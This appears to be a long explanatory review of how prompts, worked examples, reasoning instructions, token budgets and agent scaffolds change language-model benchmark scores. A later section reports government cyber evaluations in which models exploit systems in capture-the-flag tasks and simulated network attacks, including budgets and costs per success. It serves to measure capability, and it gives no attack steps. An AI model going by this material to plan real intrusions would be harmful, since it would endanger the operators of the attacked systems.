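Several reports describe reasoning models performing worse with examples in the prompt. The most quoted remark comes from DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model: "Few-shot prompting consistently degrades its performance." DeepSeek advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the form of the answer. The report gives no scores with and without examples, so a reader can't tell how large the loss was or on which tasks it occurred.

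*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) compared prompts with and without examples on medical exam questions. The team's earlier method, Medprompt, had raised GPT-4's scores by showing it similar solved questions with reasoning for each new question and combining several of its answers. OpenAI's o1-preview scored higher with a plain prompt than GPT-4 did with Medprompt, and adding examples lowered o1-preview's performance. Both models are now old.

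*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) likewise reports that worked examples taken from the benchmark significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. Even model-written examples left the most advanced of these models below their zero-shot scores. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between guidance and distraction. On this account, the model has to match the examples' style and layout and fit their content into its own reasoning, which distracts it even when the examples give no useful guidance.

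*Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning in scenarios with altered rules. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1, answered every question correctly without examples, but with them its accuracy was between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. Examples also lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, from 89% to 67% under one set of rules. Qwen-2.5-72B, another instruction-tuned model, stayed at 97% or higher throughout. Whether a model counts as a reasoning model is therefore not enough to predict how examples will affect its score.

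The content of the examples matters too. *DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues at Google Research, 2026) tested models in 12 Southeast Asian languages, with three examples and with none. The examples notably lowered scores on mathematical and scientific reasoning. They contained only questions and answers, whereas the zero-shot prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Han and colleagues suggest that the models copied the short form and skipped the reasoning. If they are right, the test with examples measured how well the models could answer without reasoning first, which is a different ability from the one the benchmark's name suggests.

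### Where examples still help

Examples are still nearly indispensable for many base models. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested the base version of Gemma-2-9B with no examples and with three worked examples, using 50 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The last column gives their scores for the instruction-tuned version on much larger sets of questions.

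| Benchmark | Base model, no examples | Base model, three examples | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50% | 76% | 86.5% |
| MMLU | 16% | 70% | 74.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 36% | 57.9% |

On MMLU, guessing at random among the four options would score about 25%, so a score of 16% must include many responses with no usable answer. The model already had the knowledge, since three examples on other questions could hardly supply the answers to these. With 50 questions per benchmark the figures are rough, but a gain of 54 points is far too large to be due to chance.

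In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026) tested base models on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and varied the length of the worked solutions in the prompt. Longer solutions generally raised the score, though models differed. On harder problems, the team worried that examples would limit how long a model reasoned, so it gave none and let the model decide how long to reason.

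The Yandex report also includes an unplanned comparison. The team ran the programming test LiveCodeBench both ways, and the table shows the share of problems each base model solved on its first attempt.

| Base model | One worked example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1% | close to 0% |

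With one example, the first three models score almost the same. Without it, 26 points separate the best from the worst of them, and DeepSeek's model solves almost nothing. The example appears to lower the Yandex model's score by ten points and raise Nemotron's by sixteen. Part of each difference may come from the temperature, which was 0 with the example and 1.0 without. Yandex's model had a final training stage devoted to reasoning, which may be why it scored so well without the example. "Base model" now covers systems with quite different training, and the old rule that base models need examples holds for only some of them.

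Examples can also help instruction-tuned models when the task depends on a convention that the instructions leave vague. In the *DEEPSEA* comparison, most models did better with three examples on question answering and summarisation, the reverse of the result on reasoning. Eight of the 12 languages, including Lao, Khmer and Ilocano, have little text available for training. Han and colleagues think the examples showed the expected form and also helped the models use what they knew of the language, though they did not separate the two effects.

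One of their error analyses shows how much the form of an answer can affect the score on such a task. The question-answering test requires models to copy their answers word for word from a passage, and it scores them by counting overlapping words. Without examples, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73.8 out of 100 in English, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.9. The researchers traced Luna's lower score to paraphrasing. A few examples with copied answers might have closed part of this gap.

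Examples have mixed effects on text classification. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared prompts containing four examples with prompts containing none and found that GPT-5.2 typically gained between 1 and 3%. The larger gains, nearly 4%, came on more subjective tasks such as recognising sarcasm. This may be because people disagree about where irony ends and sarcasm begins, and examples can show how a dataset's annotators separated the two, which is hard to state in an instruction. The smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%. On sorting news items by topic, examples raised its score by 7.75 points when it answered directly but only 1.07 points when it reasoned first, so reasoning seems to provide some of the same benefit as examples.

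By contrast, *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that adding examples sharply lowered Llama 3.3-70B's F1 score on a classification task. F1 combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The model scored 0.91 without examples, 0.64 with two, and about 0.78 with five or eight. According to the paper, the examples led the model to write longer, more deliberative responses, in which the right label might appear among irrelevant text. If so, the examples made the model's answers harder to score without making it worse at classifying.

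Images are another case where a description may not be enough. On *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, a 2025 benchmark of questions about materials science images, GPT-4o scored 52% on one group of questions without examples and 74% with sixteen. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did notably worse with examples on the same benchmark.

### Prompts with hundreds of examples

GPT-3 could take in a prompt of only about 2,000 tokens, which kept the number of examples small. Later models can take in hundreds of thousands. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples and reported large gains over a handful on many tasks, including translation into languages with little training text. With so many examples, a model can learn a new pairing of inputs and answers, or even one that contradicts its training.

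A more recent test on familiar tasks found a much smaller gain from examples. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 100, 200 or 300 fixed examples on six tests of 200 questions each. The average score was 74.5% without examples and 76.9%, 77.8% and 76.9% with 100, 200 and 300. When a search program instead picked the five examples most similar to each question from the pool of 300, the average was 78.3%, so five well-chosen examples did at least as well as all 300 and used far fewer tokens.

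None of these differences has been shown to be statistically significant. Krazius and colleagues compared only the best and second-best methods on each test and found no significant difference. The averages also combine gains and losses. The score on elementary mathematics rose from 54.5% to 62.5% with 100 examples, while the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 90% to 88.5%.

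The gain in mathematics may not contradict the *DEEPSEA* result, because the two zero-shot prompts differed. The *DEEPSEA* prompt included an instruction to reason, while Krazius and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to give only the letter of the right option. That instruction already ruled out reasoning, so their examples could not suppress it, and any benefit from the examples would show. An instruction to reason might have raised the score by more than any number of examples.

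### Do examples mainly teach format?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that for capable models, examples serve mainly to get the answer into the expected form. Their best evidence comes from the marking error. Using the faulty marking program, they gradually replaced the content of the examples with "xxx". The examples kept some of their benefit when only the closing phrase "So the answer is" remained, but accuracy fell to the zero-shot level when that phrase was replaced too. Because the phrase contains no mathematics, it could only have helped with the marking.

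The researchers also damaged the examples by replacing half the words, shuffling all of them or blanking them all out. The Qwen2.5 models mostly scored about as well as before. The researchers infer that strong models ignore the content of examples and rely on the instructions. They also include pictures of the model's attention (the weights it gives to earlier tokens), which show little attention on the examples.

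Saying that models "ignore" the examples is too strong. LLaMA 3.1-8B got 182 GSM8K problems wrong with eight examples in the prompt and 183 wrong without them, but only 91 of these were the same problems. Adding the examples corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong. Any change to a prompt changes some answers in both directions, so this doesn't show that the model learned anything from the examples. But the examples did influence what it wrote, even though they had low attention weights, so low weights are weak evidence of no influence.

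Other results don't fit a narrow reading of "format". Examples still made older and smaller models more accurate after Cheng and colleagues had corrected the marking. Gemma's base model gained 26 points on GSM8K without adopting the examples' numbered steps; none of its responses had three or more steps, with or without examples. Examples with longer solutions helped base models on MATH-500, although a short solution shows the form of the final answer just as well. The sarcasm examples presumably showed GPT-5.2 what the annotators counted as sarcasm, since it would have no trouble writing a one-word label.

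More broadly, models tend to imitate the responses in the examples, including their length and how much reasoning precedes the answer, and this explains nearly all of these results. Examples raise the score when they lead to a better response than the model would have given without them, as with a base model that would otherwise ramble, and lower it when they lead to a worse one. For instance, a model shown three bare answers may leave out the page of working it would otherwise have written. A capable model given good instructions already responds well, so examples can lower its score more than they can raise it. The main exceptions are tasks where the examples contain information the model lacks, such as an unusual labelling rule or a rare language.

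This account is an interpretation of separate experiments, none of which tested it as a whole. A direct test would give one reasoning model the same questions with examples that show no working, short working, or working as long as the model's own. The marking would accept any clear answer.

### When a few-shot score is fair

The number of examples can change the result of a comparison between models. On LiveCodeBench, three of the base models would rank level with one example, but one of them would rank far ahead without examples. To measure what each model can do, an evaluator should therefore use the tuning questions to choose, separately for each model, how many examples to include, which ones and in what order.

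The baseline matters just as much when researchers test a new method. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* warns that a few-shot baseline can underestimate a modern model and make a new technique look better than it is. With a weaker model, a zero-shot baseline can have the same effect. *LogicDiff* (2026) proposes a technique for a diffusion language model, which fills in a block of masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Without examples, the technique raised the score on GSM8K from 22.0% to 60.7%. With eight worked examples and twice as many tokens for the answer, the model scored 70.0% whether or not it used the technique. Reporting both comparisons was good practice, because the first alone would have suggested a large advance.

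A low score is weak evidence that a reasoning model lacks an ability if the prompt contained short or answer-only examples. Older benchmarks often include such examples by default because their creators wrote them for base models. An evaluator who reuses them in a safety test risks underestimating the model, and adding a zero-shot run takes little extra work.

People who ask a chatbot a question seldom have three similar questions with answers to include, so a zero-shot prompt is usually closer to what they write, though probably tidier. A company that sorts customer letters into its own categories, by contrast, has thousands of old letters already labelled with the right category, and its programmers can put some of them into a prompt template that the staff never see. Few-shot testing with that company's examples would realistically measure what its staff get, but a few-shot score with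 a benchmark's own examples reflects hardly anyone's use.

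## Reasoning instructions and token budgets

Worked examples can get a model to write out its reasoning, but in 2022 researchers found that adding one short sentence to the prompt had much of the same effect. Most models now reason without being told to, and the harder choice for evaluators is how many tokens to let them use.

### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 arithmetic problems with no examples in the prompt. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of problems that each take several calculations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The researchers prompted the model twice for each problem. The first prompt elicited its reasoning, and the second fed that reasoning back, followed by a phrase such as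 "Therefore, the answer is", to get the answer.

The usual explanation is that a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that answers a three-step problem at once has to do all three steps in the computation for the first token of its answer. If it writes the steps down, it can read each result before working out the next. The other scores fit this explanation. On easier problems that don't need several steps, the sentence raised accuracy from 74.6% to 78.0% on one set and lowered it from 72.2% to 69.6% on the other. It didn't help with common-sense questions, and small models gained almost nothing.

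Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 sentences on MultiArith. "First," did nearly as well as the original sentence, at 77.3%, while "Let's think" reached only 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the score with no added sentence. So the sentence had to lead the model to write out steps to raise accuracy much.

Some of the published gains came from how answers were extracted. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% without reasoning, far below chance, and 54.8% with it. When the researchers changed the wording of the request for the final answer, the score without reasoning rose to 54.3%, which eliminated almost all of the 42-point gain. The same change raised the MultiArith score without reasoning only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so nearly all of the gain on that test came from reasoning.

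### The instruction in 2025

Three years later, the Wharton group that had tested polite prompts ran a similar test of this instruction. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 25 times under each of three conditions. They told the model to answer directly without explanation or thinking in the first condition, told it to think step by step in the second, and gave it only the question in the third, with no instruction about reasoning or format.

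Five of the models were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Compared with the direct prompt, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. Responses took 5 to 15 seconds longer, an increase of 35 to 600%.

The instruction helped the three reasoning models little or not at all. It raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made responses take 20 to 80% longer.

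The instruction also made some models less consistent. The number of questions answered correctly on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each new chain of thought gives the model another chance to make a mistake on a question it would otherwise get right. This might matter to a company that needs the same answer every time, though a user who asks once would hardly notice.

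The gains for the ordinary models look larger than they are because the direct prompt forbade reasoning. Many of these models wrote out some reasoning when given only the question, so part of the 13.5% gain exists because the direct prompt lowered their scores. An instruction to give only the letter of an option, like the one Krazius and colleagues used, may lower scores in the same way. All eight models are more than a year old, but there is no obvious reason why newer reasoning models would benefit more from being told to reason.

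### A record set with 32 samples

A model can also reason through the same question several times. Google used this method when it introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023. *Gemini* (2023) reported a score of 90.04% on MMLU and called Gemini Ultra the first model to exceed the test creators' estimate of 89.8% for human experts. It gave the previous best result as 86.4%, GPT-4's score in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

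The setups behind these scores were very different. OpenAI had put five solved examples in the prompt. Google had Gemini Ultra write 32 chains of thought for each question and counted the answers. If agreement passed a threshold, which Google had chosen on separate questions, the most common answer was final. Otherwise the model's single most likely answer without reasoning counted. Google's results table also gave both models' scores under both setups:

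| Setup | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 led by 2.7 points with five examples, and Gemini Ultra led by about the same margin with 32 samples. With five examples, Gemini Ultra scored well below the human experts. Google published all four numbers, and its claim about 32 samples holds when both models are tested that way. But Google ran that comparison itself, using the method it had found worked best for Gemini Ultra. Comparing 90.04% with 86.4% mixes a difference between models with a difference between setups, so it is weak evidence of which model knew more.

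### Serial and parallel spending

Researchers call the computation a model uses while answering *inference compute* or *test-time compute*, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. The number of tokens is a rough measure of it. An evaluator can use a token budget *serially*, on one long attempt in which the model can check its work and correct mistakes, or in *parallel*, on several separate attempts at the same task.

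The usual measure for parallel attempts is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% |
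| 50% | 50% | 96.9% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

The formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks on a test and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each one. Both average 50% with one attempt per task, but with ten attempts the first stays at 50% and the second reaches 99.9%. So an evaluator can't calculate pass@k from an average score and needs repeated attempts at each task.

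A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can run each program against tests, and a person trying passwords knows at once when one works, but a patient who gets ten different diagnoses has no such check. On a multiple-choice test, pass@k is close to meaningless, since random guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of 94%.

Without a way to check answers, a user can still take the most common one. Kojima and colleagues report that with PaLM, the step-by-step sentence raised the GSM8K score from 12.5% to 43.0%, and a vote over several chains of thought raised it to 70.1%. Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, its pass@10 is 99.4% however the wrong answers are distributed. A large enough vote will nearly always be right if the rest of the responses are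 scattered over many wrong answers, but nearly always wrong if one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time.

### Seven benchmarks with very large budgets

The most thorough recent comparison of budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They used five benchmarks, which were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench Hard (medical conversations that a language model marks against criteria written by doctors).

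They added earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. Those results cover ten models on a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They also cover five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

The researchers made three changes to ordinary practice. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million on the simulated attack. They also used *context compaction*, in which a summary written by the model replaced the earlier text once the running text passed 130,000 tokens. This let the model continue past the limit on how much text it can read at once. Finally, they let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but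 a run ended early if another language model judged that three or more submissions in a row were the same.

Each model had five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one, each submission returned the same confirmation that the answer had been saved. In the other, the model received feedback on whether its answer was correct (or how many points it had earned, on HealthBench), and the run ended with the first fully correct answer.

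The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the budget in the study, with both conditions combined.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
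| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is fewer than two problems. The small gains on the software benchmarks partly reflect where the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that improvement must come before 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench, so evaluators who stop at 1 million tokens greatly underestimate performance there, and raising the budget beyond 7.3 million adds little.

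Newer models made better use of large budgets. The researchers compared models on six benchmarks, leaving out the simulated attack because it is a single task, and counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts solved it. Later models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks, solved those tasks more consistently on all but HealthBench, and needed fewer tokens per solved task on four. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A test with a small budget can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is.

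### Ten short attempts or one long one

McFadyen and colleagues also compared serial and parallel runs using the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single run of 5 million tokens solved 41.7% of questions on average. Ten runs of 500,000 tokens solved 60.6%, counting a question as solved if any run solved it. On FrontierMath, the same change raised the score only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. Hard mathematics and software tasks seem to need long attempts, and ten short ones may all stop before the model makes much progress.

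The Humanity's Last Exam result is fairly reliable. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could solve by guessing repeatedly. They also had two stronger models recheck a sample of the marking, and the original judge had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

The gain on HealthBench was larger, from 50.1% to 78.4%, but it is harder to trust. The differences between the judge's scores and those of the stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out. That is true of an average, but pass@10 depends on the best of ten attempts, so one score that is too high by chance can produce a pass. An answer passed if it scored at least 0.38. Suppose every attempt deserves 0.2 and the marking errors are independent and follow a bell curve. One attempt then has a 23%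 chance of passing, and at least one of ten has a 92% chance. The actual errors tend to cluster on the same questions, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but some of the 28-point gain could be noise.

### Knowing whether an answer is correct

Allowing more than one submission raised scores on every benchmark. The next table gives the gain from the first submission to the best result.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
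|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Feedback significantly raised the chance of eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model that learned its answer was wrong could try another, and scores kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, 90% of the gain came within three submissions, and most unsuccessful runs ended with the model repeating itself.

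The 25-point gain has little bearing on ordinary use, because someone who already has the answers to an exam doesn't need a model to take it. Feedback on correctness is realistic for tasks that come with their own check, such as making a program pass its tests or breaking into an account. McFadyen and colleagues make the same distinction and advise evaluators to justify the feedback by the situation they want to represent.

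Even the scores without feedback reflect some outside help, because the researchers credited a run if any of its submissions was correct, although the model could not know which one that was. When they credited only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small trial suggested that another language model could pick the best submission often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. Until this selection works reliably, a user who cannot check answers can expect worse results than the published curves show.

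### Cyber tasks that take millions of tokens

Large token budgets have made a considerable difference in tests of computer break-ins, where there is usually a clear sign of success. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how the institute and the security company Irregular ran their private tests with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have understated what they could do.

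The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Gaining another 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. Individual runs were still fairly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Evaluation becomes expensive because evaluators repeat many tasks several times.

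Irregular proposes using *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, to judge how large a budget is worthwhile. In an invented example, runs that cost $1 and succeed 1% of the time cost $100 per success, while runs that cost $10 and succeed 25% of the time cost $40 per success. If the evaluator lets runs continue to $40 each and the success rate rises only to 30%, the cost per success goes back up to $133, because much of the money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a guide to what an economical attacker might spend. To measure the most a model can do, the evaluator has to keep raising the budget beyond that point as long as the model is still solving new tasks.

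AISI also expresses cyber ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI had estimated with the same budget that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above that trend.

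The institute acknowledges that 2.5 million tokens is a low limit that understates what models can do. It kept the limit to compare new models with old ones, and because the newest models succeeded too often without the limit for the institute to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

In the later summary, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon for the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If steepness means doublings per year, a horizon that appeared to double every four months at the small budget would double every two and a half months at the large one. The 14-hour estimate calls for caution because the longest task took 12 hours when AISI described the suite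 in the earlier post, and any estimate beyond the longest task depends on the fitted curve.

AISI attributes the steeper trend to longer tasks needing more tokens. Across its own tasks and software tasks from the research group METR, it compared the time a human needs with the fewest tokens any model used to succeed. When the human time doubled, the token count rose by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2, though individual tasks varied a lot. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where the newest models would outperform older ones.

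One example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

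The first version was still improving at 100 million tokens, so AISI expected a larger budget to help further. McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version levelled off before that point, with an average that was high but below the full 32 steps. Neither result shows how the models would do against a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off security alerts.

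### Where extra tokens stop helping

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models may have lacked medical knowledge that longer reasoning couldn't supply, and the test offered no tools for looking it up. The marking may also be too noisy to register small improvements. McFadyen and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right, and they note that another setup might produce larger gains.

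Scores may commonly level off over a wide enough range of token budgets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds diminishing returns and a plateau beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it covers. Models trained with more computation scored higher at any budget, so a weaker model could only partly make up the difference by using more tokens on each answer. This is compatible with AISI's results, since the plateau can lie far beyond the budget of an ordinary test.

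Longer runs can also make a model's answer worse. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that the model sometimes reached the right answer, kept writing unnecessary steps and changed it to a wrong one. The HealthBench models that replaced good answers did something similar. AISI's curves can't show this harm, because a run keeps its credit once it has produced a correct submission, so the curves never fall. An evaluator who wants to know what a user would get from a longer run should also plot the score of the model's final answer.

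### Reading a score as a point on a curve

AISI asks evaluators to report performance over a range of budgets because a single score doesn't show whether the model had reached its limit or run out of tokens. If the score levels off well before the budget ends, more tokens of the same kind would probably add little. If it is still rising, the final score is a lower bound on the elicited maximum. McFadyen and colleagues count a score as still rising if it gains at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens near the end of the range. All ten models were still improving by this generous standard at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks.

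A curve also lets readers compare models tested with different token budgets. If one laboratory reports a score at 1 million tokens and another at 10 million, the two scores are not directly comparable, but readers can compare the models if both laboratories publish results across the whole range. The left-hand end of the curve shows the results available to a user with a small token allowance, and the right-hand end shows what a well-funded group can reach. However, of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for the five main benchmarks and the cyber tests, 42 did not state even a token limit.

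Producing the whole curve takes little more work than producing its last point. The evaluator runs each task once at the largest budget, records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, and counts the successes that came within each smaller limit. This assumes that the model works the same way whatever its limit. A model told that it has only 1 million tokens might work faster and do better than the first 1 million tokens of a longer run suggest, so it is worth checking the curve with a few separate runs at a small budget.

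## Tools, scaffolds and the repair of failed runs

A model can use millions of tokens on a task only if a scaffold keeps giving it new input. But if the scaffold cuts off half the instructions or a tool crashes, the evaluator records a failure and learns almost nothing about the model from it.

### One agent run, step by step

A model that works through a scaffold with tools is an *agent*. Suppose its task is to find a shop's best month. A run might go like this:

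1. The scaffold sends the model a general message that lists the available tools, followed by the task: "The file sales.csv gives a shop's takings for each day of 2025. Submit the name of the month with the highest total."
2. The model reasons briefly and writes a *tool call*, a command in a fixed format that the scaffold can recognise. This one requests the first five lines of the file.
3. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the output to the text that the model reads next.
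4. The model writes a Python script to add up the takings by month. The script stops with an error, because the entry for 25 December is "closed" instead of a number.
5. The model reads the error message, changes the script to skip such entries and runs it again. This time the output lists twelve totals, and November's is the highest.
6. The model calls the submission tool with the answer "November". The scaffold ends the run, and a program scores the answer.

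Researchers call this loop of acting and reading the result ReAct. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the version the institute used for cybersecurity tasks. If the model writes a message without a tool call, the scaffold inserts a prompt to continue. A run ends if the model uses up its token budget or reaches the limit on how much text it can read at once. The full record of the run is its *transcript*.

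### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

Commercial coding products put far more engineering into this loop, so an evaluator who uses a plain scaffold might underestimate a model. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with METR's usual measure, the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

The research group normally uses ReAct or a scaffold called Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. Claude Code and Codex are coding programs that Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, have optimised for their own models.

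Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When the researcher repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. One likely reason the products did no better is that people normally check on them as they work, whereas the test ran without anyone present. GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by offering further help, even though there was no user.

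Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in 2026, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard covers 18 models and typically runs each on a benchmark with two scaffolds, one general and one designed for that benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After the researchers controlled for cost and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

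Those comparisons depend heavily on the baseline, the leaderboard's general scaffold, which requires a model to write Python code for every action, even a web search. Gundlach and colleagues also had Claude Opus analyse the data under their guidance, and they call the work a first pass. Their results are compatible with METR's, because METR did not measure cost and compared only scaffolds that worked reasonably well. A simple, sound scaffold may score close to the best available but cost far more to run than a specialised one.

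Scaffolds also affected models unevenly. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, switching to the specialised scaffold made some models more accurate and others less. The ranking of the models changed substantially on most of the benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to use the scaffold that people will work with to predict ordinary performance, and to try several scaffolds and take the best result to find a model's maximum.

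### GPT-4 before and after its developer's training

In an early experiment, METR (2024) compared how much a developer's own training improves a model with how much an outside group can improve it afterwards. The researchers tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 195 tasks that they had not used to develop their agents, including programming, repairing servers and answering science questions. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, and scores had levelled off by that point.

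| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic scaffold | 5% (± 2) |
| GPT-4 as updated in June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% (± 6) |
| The same model, with the group's best scaffold | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a product, accounts for the rise from 5% to 30%. The group's best agent gained about as much when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5. The group's own additions included tools for browsing and editing files. Its best scaffold also generated eight possible actions at every step and chose among them with a second model, which the group had trained on 8,947 human ratings. Together, these additions added eight percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

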